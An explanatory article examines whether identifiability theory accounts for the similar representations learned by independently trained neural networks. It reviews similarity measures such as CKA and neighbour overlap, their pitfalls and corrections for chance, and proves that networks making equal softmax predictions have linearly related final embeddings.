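# Does identifiability theory explain why neural networks learn similar representations?

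## What is the argument from identifiability to universality?

A neural network is a function with many adjustable weights, arranged in layers that each turn one vector of numbers into another. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs suit some task, such as naming the object in a photograph or predicting the next word of a text. The vector that a layer computes for an input is the network's representation of that input at that layer. In practice, researchers look at many inputs together. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023), a survey of ways to compare networks, uses "representation" for the table of a layer's activations, with one row for each of N inputs and one column for each of the layer's D neurons.

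*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) lists the few ingredients of a training run: an architecture, a dataset, a task (written as a loss, a number that training is meant to reduce) and a learning rule that starts from random weights. The seed is the number that fixes the random choices in a run, such as the initial weights and the order of the data. Two runs that differ only in their seeds end with different weights.

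The representations of different neural networks often look alike after some realignment, a pattern called universality. Simon and colleagues collect reports of this across seeds, network widths, architectures and training sets, and even between vision models and language models. Minyoung Huh and co-authors named this observation the Platonic Representation Hypothesis in 2024.

One proposed explanation comes from identifiability theory, an old part of statistics. Suppose there is only one best way to predict the data, and only one representation can support those predictions, apart from harmless changes of coordinates. Then every network that trains well enough must learn that representation, whatever its random seed.

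### Which differences between two networks do not count?

The whole argument depends on what counts as a "harmless change of coordinates." Renumbering the neurons in a layer is one example, because their order is arbitrary. If we swap neurons 3 and 7 along with their connections, the network computes exactly what it did before, but two columns of its table change places. A column-by-column comparison would wrongly show a difference.

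Much larger changes are harmless in the same sense. Suppose the next layer begins by multiplying the activations X by a weight matrix W. If we replace X with XA and W with A⁻¹W, where A is any invertible matrix, the product is still XW. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) points out that everything downstream therefore stays the same. An invertible linear map can rotate the cloud of points, stretch it along some directions and shear it, but it never makes two distinct points coincide.

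Anyone who compares two networks therefore has to choose beforehand which transformations to ignore. This choice sorts representations into equivalence classes, with two representations in the same class if an ignored transformation turns one into the other. Klabunde and colleagues describe six common choices, including reorderings of neurons, rotations and invertible linear maps, and they hold that a similarity measure should be invariant to exactly the chosen transformations.

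Kornblith and colleagues think that treating two representations as the same whenever an invertible linear map relates them is too permissive. Gradient descent learns fastest along the directions in which its inputs vary most, so stretching a representation changes how training proceeds even when it leaves the current output the same. They also prove that when a layer has at least as many neurons as there are test inputs, any measure unaffected by invertible linear maps gives every pair of full-rank tables the same score.

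Three measures recur in this literature:

- Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds the weighted sums of neurons in each network that correlate best across the two networks, then further such pairs, and averages the correlations. No invertible linear map can change its score.
- Centred kernel alignment (CKA) computes the inner product between every two inputs within each network and asks how well the two resulting tables of inner products agree. It ignores only rotations and overall scale.
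- A Procrustes map is the rotation, with reflection allowed, that brings one set of vectors closest to the other. The distance that remains serves as the measure.

Whether two representations count as similar can depend on the measure. For example, if a representation has 100 uncorrelated coordinates of equal variance and we multiply one of them by 100, CCA gives the original and the stretched version a perfect score of 1, while linear CKA gives them about 0.10.

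### What does it mean to identify a representation?

In classical statistics, a parameter is identifiable if different values of it always produce different distributions of data. Suppose that in a model each observation equals a + b plus noise. The values a = 1 and b = 4 produce the same distribution of data as a = 2 and b = 3, so no amount of data can determine a and b individually. Their sum is identifiable, but the pair is identifiable only up to adding some amount to one number and subtracting it from the other.

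The weights of a neural network fail this test because reordering the neurons changes the weights but not the predictions. Researchers therefore ask whether representations are identifiable instead. *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) gives a general definition, in which f_θ is the representation that goes with weights θ. The representation is statistically identifiable up to a group H of transformations if, for any two settings θ and θ′ that minimise the expected loss (the average over the whole data distribution), some h in H turns f_θ′ into f_θ. A looser version lets the two differ by a small distance ε after the transformation.

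Statistical identifiability concerns only whether training runs agree with each other. Structural identifiability is stronger because it requires training to recover the hidden variables that generated the data, such as the position of a lamp in a photograph, again up to some group of transformations.

Nelson and colleagues use a misspecified regression to show that a fit can be statistically identifiable without recovering the true structure. If the truth is y = x² plus noise, with x spread evenly between 0 and 1, everyone who fits a straight line by least squares to unlimited data gets y = x − 1/6. The fit is statistically identifiable because everyone gets the same line, but the true relationship is a parabola. Likewise, agreement among trained networks doesn't prove that they have found the real structure of the world.

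Reizinger, Balestriero and colleagues (2025) had made nearly the same distinction, between "relative" and "absolute" identifiability, in *Position*, a paper calling for an empirically grounded identifiability theory. Relative identifiability is slightly broader than statistical identifiability because it allows the two models to be different networks with different losses. This matters because people claim universality across different architectures as well as different seeds.

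Structural identifiability implies statistical identifiability. If two networks each match the hidden variables up to an invertible linear map, then undoing the first network's map and applying the second's turns the first network's representation into the second's. This gives a second, more ambitious argument for universality, because it could apply to any two models that recover the same hidden variables. However, it requires assumptions about how the world produces data, which are hard to check.

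### The argument in four premises

The direct route, without assumptions about hidden variables, goes as follows:

1. The data fix a unique best predictor.
2. Trained networks come close to it.
3. Networks with equal predictions have representations that are equal up to an invertible linear map.
4. The similarity that researchers measure is this equality.

For premise 1, suppose a network outputs a probability for each possible answer and is trained on the cross-entropy loss (the average negative logarithm of the probability it gives the correct answer). The expected loss equals the KL divergence between the true probabilities and the network's, plus a constant that depends only on the data. The divergence is zero only when the two sets of probabilities agree. So if the network can express the true probabilities, they are the only optimum, at least on inputs that the training distribution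 can produce (its support).

Real networks may not be able to express the true output probabilities. Nelson and colleagues argue that the closest approximation is still unique for each input, provided that every possible output has some positive probability. Their argument assumes that the output vectors of the last layer are fixed, but training chooses those vectors too, so two different choices could in principle fit equally well. The requirement of positive probability also fails for a dataset in which each photograph has exactly one correct label. The loss then keeps falling as the network's scores grow, so there is no best predictor.

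Premise 2 is a claim about practice, but Reizinger and colleagues note that identifiability results assume infinite data and a global optimum, and leave out how a network starts and how fast it learns. They also warn that models with slightly different losses near the optimum can differ qualitatively. The argument also has a logical gap, because premise 3 requires equal predictions and premise 2 provides only close ones. Filling it requires a guarantee that nearly equal predictions bring nearly equal representations.

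Premise 3 is a theorem. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) state it in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* for models whose last step is an inner product followed by a softmax, provided the model's vectors are varied enough. The trick with A and A⁻¹ shows that linear changes to the last representation before the output can leave the predictions unchanged, and the theorem adds that no other changes to it can.

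Premise 4 gets the least attention, and it can fail in two ways. First, a linear guarantee implies a perfect CCA score but not a high CKA score, as the stretched coordinate above shows, so a high CKA between two networks is evidence of more agreement than premise 3 can explain. Second, a measure that ignores too many differences may indicate meaningless agreement.

Several papers from the autumn of 2026 address this point. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues that nobody can judge the Platonic hypothesis true or false before specifying the object compared and the equivalence used. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) find that conflicting conclusions about convergence can come from different alignment criteria, and that the training procedure and objective determine which criteria independent runs reliably meet. *Same-State Pairs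 Make One JEPA Proof of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis Vacuous* (2026) examines a theorem that derives agreement up to a single rotation for one family of self-supervised models. It concludes that the theorem does not carry over to the experiments it was meant to explain. A uniqueness proof can therefore be valid without explaining the measured similarity.

### Who argues this way, and how strongly?

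Reizinger and colleagues make a cautious version of the argument about self-supervised learning, in which the training signal comes from the data themselves, for instance by hiding part of an input and predicting it. Many self-supervised objectives are forms of cross-entropy minimisation, and the paper takes this as evidence about why networks trained on different objectives resemble each other. It claims that Platonic convergence "can emerge" in self-supervised learning, but adds that current identifiability theory cannot explain the empirical success of such learning.

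They also expect convergence to have limits. Many vision models are trained to ignore augmentations such as random crops and colour changes. If the augmentations alter a hidden variable, it may be impossible to recover, so networks trained with different augmentations could learn different representations. They propose a broader theory that would account for training dynamics, finite samples and the biases of architectures. It is still a research programme, and nobody can yet derive a similarity score from it.

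Nelson and colleagues make a narrower and firmer claim, about retraining the same model on the same data. Perfect optimisation on infinite data would give a classifier or a GPT-style language model the same final representation every time, up to an unknown linear map. They also measured how far real pairs fall short of this, expressing the average error as a share of the diameter of the representation space:

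| Independently trained pair | Best reordering of neurons | Best rotation and rescaling | Best linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M (language model) | 21.9% | 15.0% | 13.1% |
| ResNet-18 (image classifier) | 38.2% | 20.6% | 17.5% |

If the theorem held exactly, the last column would be all zeros, so these networks agree less closely than the ideal. But they also agree more closely than the theorem requires. A general linear map has more than twice as many free parameters as a rotation but removes only slightly more of the error, so the two networks differ by little stretching. Premise 3 gives no reason to expect that. Nelson and colleagues call convergence between different kinds of model "largely unaddressed by existing theory", because the available results rest on different assumptions about the data for different models.

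Zhou and Klindt (2026) make the boldest version of the argument in *Complete or Sparse*, which takes the structural route. They assume that the labels' scores depend linearly on a set of hidden variables. They prove that any optimal network with enough dimensions must then represent those variables linearly in the part of its representation that the output layer reads. Under further assumptions, single neurons match single variables. If that happens in real systems, neurons that respond to one clear concept should have counterparts in other systems.

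Zhou and Klindt tested this by correlating a score for each neuron's interpretability with the strength of its best match in another system. The correlation was positive for all twelve ordered pairs of four vision models, and positive but weaker among three language models. Between the visual cortices of two macaques it was 0.158 in one direction and 0.135 in the other, and neither was statistically significant. Zhou and Klindt regard the pattern as consistent with identifiability driving convergence on shared hidden variables, but they urge caution because real systems differ from their idealised setting. The caution seems right, because any cause that makes some concepts both easy to interpret and commonly learned would produce the same correlation.

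### What would a successful explanation have to do?

Simon and colleagues list identifiability alongside other candidate explanations, including averaging over large numbers of random features, a bias built into gradient descent, and structure shared by natural datasets. They add that the range and extent of convergence are not fully known. To be a better explanation than these, identifiability has to account for the similarity people have observed in middle layers as well as the last one, and between models with different architectures and objectives. It also has to account for the degree of similarity, since measured scores fall anywhere between none and perfect, while a theorem about exact optima yields only perfect agreement.

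An explanation should also predict where similarity fails, and the theory has a definite result about narrow networks. Zhou and Klindt show that when a network has fewer dimensions than the labels require, the best representation is in general a nonlinear distortion of the hidden variables. In a simulation that required eight dimensions, nonlinear encoders beat linear ones at widths of two, four and six, and both fit almost perfectly from eight upwards. This establishes that narrow networks fail to recover the hidden variables linearly, but two such networks might still distort the variables in similar ways and so resemble each other.

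A classifier with ten classes and a 512-dimensional final representation has ten output vectors, and the differences between them span at most nine dimensions. Only the part of the representation in those dimensions affects the predictions, so the argument places no constraint on the remaining dimensions, of which there are at least 503. If independently trained classifiers also have similar representations in those remaining dimensions, the cause must be something other than the uniqueness of the best predictor.

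## How similar are independently trained networks, and can the measures be trusted?

The first attempts to measure universality compared single neurons. In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) trained four copies of one image classifier on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, changing only the random initial weights. All four reached between 58.6% and 58.9% accuracy. For each neuron in one network, they then found the neuron in the same layer of another network whose activations correlated with it best.

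The best pairs had correlations near 1 and the worst about 0.3, so some features appeared in both networks and others in only one. When Li and colleagues allowed each neuron only one partner, some of the matches became much worse. They suspected that one network might use six neurons to cover a space of features, such as human faces, that another covers with five, which leaves the sixth without a partner. They concluded that networks share low-dimensional subspaces but not the neurons that span them. Agreement was highest in the first layer and lowest in the fourth.

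If neurons are the wrong unit to compare, we can compare whole layers instead. CCA does this, but it gives equal weight to directions in which the activations vary a lot and directions in which they barely vary, so noise can affect the score. *Feature Structure Distillation with Centered Kernel Alignment in BERT Transferring* (2022) describes the attempts to fix this. SVCCA (2017) kept only the directions with high variance, and PWCCA (2018) gave more weight to the more important correlations. Kornblith and colleagues then proposed CKA in 2019.

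Part of the evidence for CKA came from a test with a known answer. If two networks differ only in their seeds, layer 5 of one should resemble layer 5 of the other more than it resembles layer 3 or layer 8. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) reports that CKA detected the similarity between corresponding layers, while several other common measures failed to. This is a reason to trust CKA when it ranks pairs of layers, but the test doesn't establish what a particular score, such as 0.8, means.

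### The measurements behind the Platonic hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, relied on a different measure, mutual nearest-neighbour overlap. Give the same n inputs to networks A and B. For each input i, let N_A(i) be the k other inputs whose representations lie closest to that of i in network A, and define N_B(i) in the same way for network B. The score is the average share of neighbours that the two networks have in common:

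overlap = (1/n) Σᵢ |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k

A score of 1 means every input has the same k nearest neighbours in both networks. Unrelated networks score k/(n − 1) on average.

Their first comparison covered 78 vision models, with k = 10 and 1,000 photographs of places. They grouped the models by how many of 19 other visual tasks each could do well. The models that did well on many tasks had similar representations, while those of the weaker models varied more. But 49 of the 78 models were small networks of one design, each trained on a different set of images, some of them synthetic. Odd training data may therefore explain part of the contrast between strong and weak models.

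The second comparison was between vision models and language models. Huh and colleagues gave 1,024 Wikipedia images to the vision models and the images' captions to the language models, then checked whether images with similar representations had captions with similar representations. Language models that were better at predicting text agreed more with the vision models, and the relationship was roughly linear. The highest score was 0.16. With k = 10, this means that the two models shared on average about 1.6 of each input's ten nearest neighbours, where chance would give 0.1 neighbours. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the gap between 0.16 and 1 is noise or a major difference.

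Several choices went into this result. Huh and colleagues first tried CKA and found only a very weak trend, even among models of the same modality. They changed the measure because CKA depends on exactly how similar unrelated things are, such as an orange and Bill Gates, and they thought this might not matter. They averaged each language model's activations over the whole caption because the last token alone gave no strong signal. They also cut off activations above the 95th percentile, and for each pair of models they reported the best score over all pairs of layers. Each choice is defensible, but later disputes are largely about how these choices affect the trend.

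### How can CKA and linear fits mislead?

Let X and Y be the tables of activations of two networks for the same inputs, with the mean of each column subtracted. Linear CKA is

CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The entries of XᵀY are proportional to the covariances between the neurons of one network and those of the other. Covariances grow with the size of the activations and the formula squares them, so a few large directions can decide the score.

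For example, suppose each network has 100 uncorrelated coordinates. One coordinate is identical in both networks and has a variance of 100. The other 99 each have a variance of 1 and are unrelated across networks. With plenty of data, CKA's numerator is proportional to 100² = 10,000 and its denominator to 100² + 99 = 10,099, so CKA is 0.99. CCA gives an average correlation of 0.01, because only one of the 100 coordinates matches.

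A single outlying input can have the same effect. If two unrelated networks have 100 neurons each, and their activations on 1,000 inputs are independent Gaussian noise, CKA is about 0.09. If one of those inputs produces an activation vector ten times longer than usual in both networks, CKA rises to about 0.48, and at thirty times it reaches about 0.97. Transformers, the architecture behind most language models, often have a few extreme activations, which is why Huh and colleagues trimmed them.

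Even without the outlier, the score in this example was 0.09 and not 0. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that the CKA of unrelated representations grows roughly in proportion to d/n, the number of dimensions divided by the number of inputs. Shi and colleagues give the exact average when we pair the inputs at random:

average CKA by chance = √(P_A · P_B) / (n − 1)

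P is the participation ratio, the effective number of directions in which a network's activations vary. In the example, P is about 91 for each network, and 91/999 is 0.09. Wider models often have a larger P, which alone can make them look more alike.

Untrained networks can also have similar representations. *Towards Understanding Learning Representations* (2018) reports some similarity between two untrained networks under a neuron-matching measure and attributes it to the common distribution of their initial weights. Neuroscientists see something similar when they fit linear maps from a network's activations to recorded brain activity. Yamins and Nayebi (2026) note in *Contravariance Theory* that untrained networks with good architectures often predict brain activity substantially better than chance, though typically less well than trained ones.

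Two wide linear layers with random weights have a CKA close to 1 on the same inputs, even though neither has learned anything, because each layer approximately preserves the inner products between its inputs. To show that training made two networks alike, researchers should therefore compare them with an untrained pair on the same inputs.

Linear fits and CCA have a different weakness, which is that they can fit anything when there are too few inputs. Suppose network A represents three inputs as (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), and network B represents them as (5, 1), (2, 2) and (0, 7). If a₁ and a₂ are A's two activations, the rule

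B = (5, 1) + a₁(−3, 1) + a₂(−5, 6)

reproduces B perfectly. But some rule of this form would have worked for any values in B, because it has six adjustable numbers and only six values to match. A fourth input puts the rule to a real test. If A represents it as (1, 1), the rule predicts (−3, 8), and an unrelated network could have put it anywhere.

The problem persists at realistic sizes. With 512 neurons per network and 1,024 inputs, a least-squares fit between two unrelated Gaussian representations explains about half of the variance (512/1,023). On new inputs, the same fit has about twice the squared error of always guessing the average. The mean squared correlation in CCA is also about one half here, and it reaches 1 once there are as many neurons as inputs, the degenerate case that Kornblith and colleagues identified. Fitting the map on some inputs and scoring it on others fixes the problem.

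### How fine is the agreement between neighbours?

The chance level of neighbour overlap, k/(n − 1), does not depend on the networks' width, but the meaning of the score depends on how many inputs the neighbours are chosen from. When *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) kept k = 10 and enlarged the pool from 1,024 image–caption pairs to 15 million, the overlap between a vision model (DINOv2) and a language model (OpenLLaMA) fell from 0.135 to 0.008.

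Koepke and colleagues explain the fall with an example. A small pool may contain only a few cars, so both models pick those cars as neighbours of a photograph of a car. In a large pool, the vision model can find cars in the same pose, while the language model finds captions about the same make of car. They conclude that the two modalities share broad categories but arrange the details differently. They also repeated the original comparison with newer language models and found that agreement levels off as models get stronger.

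Shi and colleagues reply that enlarging the pool while keeping k fixed makes the test stricter, because the ten nearest neighbours are then much closer to each input. When k grows in proportion to the pool, the overlap stays nearly constant, as Koepke and colleagues also found. The two groups mostly agree about the data but disagree about how fine-grained the similarity between networks must be to count as convergence.

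Shi and colleagues also measured how quickly overlap falls for different kinds of pairs, on pools of 256 to 16,384 captioned photographs. For vision–language pairs the median fell from 0.091 to 0.0085. If we write the overlap as proportional to nᵇ, where n is the size of the pool, the median exponents were:

| Pair of models | Median exponent b |
|---|---|
| Vision model and language model | −0.57 |
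| Two vision models | −0.21 |
| Two Pythia-410M language models with different seeds | −0.01 |
| Chance | −1.00 |

The neighbours in retrained copies of one language model still match as the comparison gets finer, whereas those in a vision model and a language model mostly stop matching. The contrast is large, although there were only four pairs of Pythia models. Universality across seeds is therefore much stronger than universality across modalities, and evidence for one isn't evidence for the other.

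### Does similarity still grow with scale after a correction for chance?

Larger models tend to be wider and deeper. Width raises the chance level of CKA, as described above. Depth raises it further when researchers report the best score over all pairs of layers, as they often do. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs and two 24-layer models have 576, and the maximum of a larger set of random scores is higher on average.

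Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects at once. They shuffle the inputs of one model, so that its rows no longer correspond to the rows of the other, and repeat the whole analysis, including the search for the best pair of layers. Many shuffles show which scores arise by chance. They take the threshold τ that unrelated models exceed at most 5% of the time, and convert each score s into

calibrated score = (s − τ) / (1 − τ)

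with 0 for any score below the threshold. A perfect score of 1 remains 1.

They applied this to 204 pairs of a vision model and a language model, using the images and captions of Huh and colleagues. For each measure they asked how strongly the score correlates with the capability of the language model:

| Measure | Correlation before calibration | Correlation after calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
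| Procrustes distance | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Neighbour overlap | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

A correlation measures how steadily a score rises, not how far, so the 0.86 for uncalibrated CKA need not conflict with the "very weak" trend that Huh and colleagues saw. Gröger and colleagues conclude that networks converge on which inputs are near each other, but not on the distances between them. They call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) similarly finds that the more strictly a measure requires distances to match, the less the agreement grows with model capacity. This holds for nearby inputs and for the data as a whole.

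Shi and colleagues object that calibration can remove a real trend in CKA. The chance level of CKA differs from layer to layer, and the threshold for a maximum is set by the layers where chance scores are highest, which may not be the layers where the two models really agree. For example, if a small model has a best CKA of 0.40 and a threshold of 0.10, and a large model has a best CKA of 0.50 and a threshold of 0.30, their calibrated scores are 0.33 and 0.29, which reverses their order. This problem largely doesn't affect neighbour overlap, because its chance level is the same for every pair of layers.

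They tested the objection on four families of language models. For each family, they computed the rank correlation between the size of the language model and its CKA with vision models, using the best pair of layers:

| Family | Trend in CKA before calibration | Trend after calibration |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

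The calibrated trend kept its sign in all four families when they chose the middle or last layer in advance. This evidence leaves open whether networks converge in their global geometry.

The reply also has weak points. The LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA families had only three sizes each, too few for any trend to reach statistical significance. Shi and colleagues predicted a clear drop for Pythia, but it didn't happen. They also predicted that the LLaMA-1 trend would stay positive if they calibrated each pair of layers before taking the maximum, but it fell to −0.88. So the order of calibrating and taking the maximum can't be the whole explanation.

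Another of Shi and colleagues' results is more worrying because it also affects neighbour overlap. When they trimmed extreme activations, as Huh and colleagues did, and subtracted the chance level, the trends in the middle layers of BLOOMZ were 0.70 for CKA and 0.84 for neighbour overlap. When Shi and colleagues only scaled each vector to unit length, without trimming, the trends became −1.00 and −0.92. In that family, whether larger language models agree more with vision models therefore depends on a preprocessing step. It is well established that models of different kinds agree more than chance, but much less certain that this agreement grows with scale.

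### Which measure tests the identifiability argument?

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* sorts the common measures by the largest group of transformations that leaves each one unchanged. For CCA, that group is the affine maps, which are invertible linear maps plus a shift. For CKA and neighbour overlap, it is the similarities, which combine rotations, shifts and changes of overall scale. For the Procrustes distance, it is the isometries, which are the similarities that preserve scale.

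The claim that networks converge means something different under each group of transformations. It can be trivially true under affine maps when there are few inputs, while models with different widths and objectives generally can't satisfy it under isometries. According to the paper, existing tests of the Platonic hypothesis compare representations roughly up to similarity transformations, mostly because of the measures researchers happened to use.

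Premise 3 of the identifiability argument is about invertible linear maps, so it makes a definite prediction for some measures and none for others:

| Measure | Score if two representations differ by an invertible linear map | Score if they are unrelated |
|---|---|---|
| Linear fit, scored on new inputs | perfect | zero or below |
| CCA | perfect | near perfect when d approaches n |
| Linear CKA | no particular value | roughly d/n when d is much smaller than n |
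| Neighbour overlap | no particular value | k/(n − 1) |

Neighbour overlap belongs in the lower half because linearly equivalent representations can have different nearest neighbours. For example, if one input is at (0, 0), a second at (1, 0) and a third at (0, 2), the second is the nearest neighbour of the first. Stretching the horizontal axis by a factor of three moves the second input to (3, 0), and the third becomes the nearest.

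An exact linear match doesn't guarantee a high CKA either. In the earlier example, stretching one coordinate out of 100 lowered CKA to about 0.10. With d coordinates, the score falls towards 1/√d as the stretch grows, so it can be arbitrarily close to zero when d is large. A low CKA is therefore not evidence against the identifiability argument. The example with one dominant coordinate reached 0.99 for two networks that were mostly unrelated, so a high CKA doesn't support the argument either.

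Shi and colleagues rank the possible kinds of agreement between networks by strength. Two networks that agree on all distances must agree on the order of those distances, and two that agree on the order must agree on every set of nearest neighbours. Neither implication holds in reverse. The idealised theory of Huh and colleagues concerns the strongest kind of agreement, while their measurements concern a kind close to the weakest. Linear equivalence follows from agreement on all distances, but it implies neither a shared order of distances nor shared neighbours, so it is not an intermediate step in this ranking.

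Shi and colleagues explain what determines the CKA between two linearly equivalent linear autoencoders. A linear autoencoder is a simple network that compresses its input into a short code with a matrix E and reconstructs the input from the code with a matrix W. Any invertible change of the code leaves the output the same if W undoes it. They prove that gradient descent with very small steps keeps the matrix EEᵀ − WᵀW at its initial value throughout training, so the random initial weights determine how stretched the final code is. Two runs almost surely end with a CKA below 1, and more data doesn't change this. If training includes weight decay (a penalty on large weights), the best codes for a given sample differ only by a rotation, so their CKA is 1.

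Experiments with these autoencoders agree with the theory. Without weight decay, none of 48 pairs of runs came within 0.01 of a perfect CKA at any finite sample size, and they failed a similar test for neighbours. With weight decay, pairs passed both tests reliably from 4,096 training examples onwards. The prediction partly failed in image classifiers, which the theorem doesn't cover, since all 96 pairs trained without weight decay on 250,000 images still agreed on neighbours. The theorem still shows that CKA between retrained networks can depend on how training went, even when the data and task fix the representation up to a linear map.

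The right test of premise 3 is therefore a linear fit scored on new inputs. Researchers should fit the map in both directions, because a network that has all of another network's features plus some extra ones will predict that network perfectly but won't be perfectly predicted by it. They should also check low-variance directions. In the example with one dominant coordinate, a linear fit explains half of the total variance, but only 1% if we first rescale the coordinates to equal variance.

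## Why do equal predictions force linearly related final representations?

Premise 3 rests on a theorem with a short proof. The theorem applies to networks whose last step takes a particular form. For each input x, the network computes a final vector f(x), the embedding. It also stores a learned vector g(y), the unembedding, for each possible output y. Both vectors have d coordinates, where d is the width of the final representation. Their inner product f(x)·g(y) is the logit of y, a score for that output. The softmax function exponentiates the scores and divides each by their total, Z(x), which turns them into probabilities:

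p(y | x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Z(x)

Most language models end like this, with one unembedding for each token (a word or part of a word). Most image classifiers do too, with one unembedding for each class.

Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, proved that two such networks with equal predictions have linearly related embeddings if their vectors are varied enough. They adapted the proof from nonlinear independent component analysis, the study of how to recover hidden sources from mixed signals. Their result covers GPT-2, GPT-3, BERT and contrastive methods, in which a network picks the right match for an input from a set of candidates that changes between examples. It doesn't cover Word2Vec, an early method for learning word vectors, because Word2Vec applies a further nonlinear function to the score.

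### The proof

Suppose network 1 (with f and g) and network 2 (with f′ and g′) have the same width d, and the probability of each output given each input is the same in both networks. They may have different architectures, because the proof doesn't depend on how a network computes its embedding.

We begin by removing Z(x), which depends on all the outputs at once. Pick any output y₀ as a pivot and compare every other output with it. In the ratio of two probabilities Z(x) cancels, and taking logarithms gives

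log p(y | x) − log p(y₀ | x) = f(x)·g₀(y), where g₀(y) = g(y) − g(y₀)

The left side contains only probabilities, and these are the same in both networks. The right sides must therefore agree too:

f(x)·g₀(y) = f′(x)·g₀′(y)

This is one equation for each output y. Now choose d outputs other than the pivot. Write their vectors g₀(y) as the columns of a d × d matrix L, and the corresponding vectors of network 2 as the columns of L′. The d equations become Lᵀf(x) = L′ᵀf′(x). If L is invertible, we can solve for f(x):

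f(x) = A f′(x), where A = (Lᵀ)⁻¹L′ᵀ

The matrix A depends only on the unembeddings, so the same A works for every input, which makes the relation linear.

A is invertible as long as network 1's embeddings f(x) span all d dimensions. If it weren't invertible, it would map the whole space into a subspace with fewer than d dimensions, and every f(x) would lie in that subspace.

The relation between the unembeddings follows by putting f(x) = A f′(x) back into the equation for a single output. This gives f′(x)·Aᵀg₀(y) = f′(x)·g₀′(y) for every x. The vectors f′(x) also span the space, so the two vectors they multiply must be equal:

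g₀(y) = (Aᵀ)⁻¹g₀′(y)

The inverse transpose cancels A in every inner product, so any two networks related in this way also make equal predictions. All the networks with a given set of predictions therefore form one linear equivalence class.

Roeder and colleagues stated the second relation for the unembeddings themselves, not their differences from a pivot, and in that form it can fail. Adding the same nonzero vector c to every unembedding changes all the logits for an input by the same amount, f(x)·c, so the softmax gives the same predictions. But if one of the unembeddings was the zero vector, it is now c, and no matrix turns zero into c. Later versions, including Nielsen and colleagues' from 2025, use differences from a pivot. Zhou and Klindt state their results in terms of the space that these differences span. Many classifiers also add a constant to each logit. With a similar adjustment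 for these constants, the same steps give f(x) = A f′(x) + b, a linear map plus a shift.

### A worked example

Suppose the representations have two dimensions and there are three outputs. Network 1 has the unembeddings (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), and network 2 has (0, 0), (2, 0) and (1, 1). With the first output as the pivot, L is the identity matrix and L′ has the columns (2, 0) and (1, 1). So A equals L′ᵀ, which has the rows (2, 0) and (1, 1). The first coordinate of f is therefore twice the first coordinate of f′, and the second coordinate of f is the sum of the two coordinates of f′.

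Suppose network 2 represents an input as f′ = (1, 1). Its logits are 0, then 2·1 + 0·1 = 2, then 1·1 + 1·1 = 2. Network 1 must represent the same input as A f′ = (2, 2), and its logits are also 0, 2 and 2. Both networks give the three outputs probabilities of about 6%, 47% and 47%. The table adds two more inputs:

| Embedding in network 2 | Embedding in network 1 | Logits in both networks |
|---|---|---|
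| (1, 1) | (2, 2) | 0, 2, 2 |
| (1, 0) | (2, 1) | 0, 2, 1 |
| (0, 1) | (0, 1) | 0, 0, 1 |

The matrix (Aᵀ)⁻¹, with rows (½, −½) and (0, 1), transforms the unembeddings. It sends (2, 0) to (1, 0) and (1, 1) to (0, 1), as it should. Choosing another pivot changes both L and L′ but gives the same A.

The two maps have to be paired. If we double every embedding in network 1 and leave its unembeddings alone, the embeddings of the two networks are still linearly related, and so are the unembeddings, so CCA would give both a perfect score. But the logits for the first input in the table become 0, 4 and 4, and the probability of the first output falls from 6% to 1%. *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that two perfect CCA scores do not ensure that two models have the same predictions.

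The formula for A allows a stricter test than fitting a linear map. Anyone with both networks' weights can compute A from the unembeddings without running either network. If the networks belong to the same equivalence class, this A should map one network's embeddings to the other's without any fitting.

### Why is the last layer so constrained?

The proof also shows that the embedding is a linear function of the network's log-probabilities. If r(x) is the vector of the d log-ratios log p(y | x) − log p(y₀ | x) for the chosen outputs, then f(x) = (Lᵀ)⁻¹r(x).

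For example, the smallest GPT-2 model has a final width of 768 and a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. Suppose we choose a pivot and 768 other tokens for which L is invertible. The relative probabilities of those 769 tokens then determine the embedding, which in turn determines the probabilities of the other 49,000 or so tokens. The embedding holds no information that the predictions lack, so two networks that make the same predictions can't have embeddings that contain different information.

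This makes the theorem look almost trivial, but it rules out nonlinear differences between the final representations of two networks that give the same answers. The networks can still transform inputs in quite different ways in earlier layers, because f can be any nonlinear function.

When two networks have varied enough vectors, whatever makes them predict alike, whether the data or the training procedure, also makes their final-layer representations alike. The similarity of those representations therefore needs no separate explanation.

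### The diversity condition

The proof needed L to be invertible and the embeddings to span the space. Together, these requirements make up the diversity condition, which requires the embeddings f(x) and the unembedding differences g₀(y) each to span all d dimensions. Network 1 must satisfy this condition, and network 2 then also satisfies it if it has the same width and predictions.

Each half of the condition rules out a different way for representations to vary without changing the predictions. If the unembedding differences have no component along some direction, a network can move its embeddings along that direction in any way. Likewise, the unembeddings can vary freely along any direction in which the embeddings have no component.

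The simplest requirement is that the model has enough outputs. K outputs give K − 1 differences from the pivot, so K must be at least d + 1. A language model easily meets this requirement because it has far more tokens than dimensions. An image classifier with 1,000 classes can meet it if its final representation has 512 dimensions, but not if it has 2,048.

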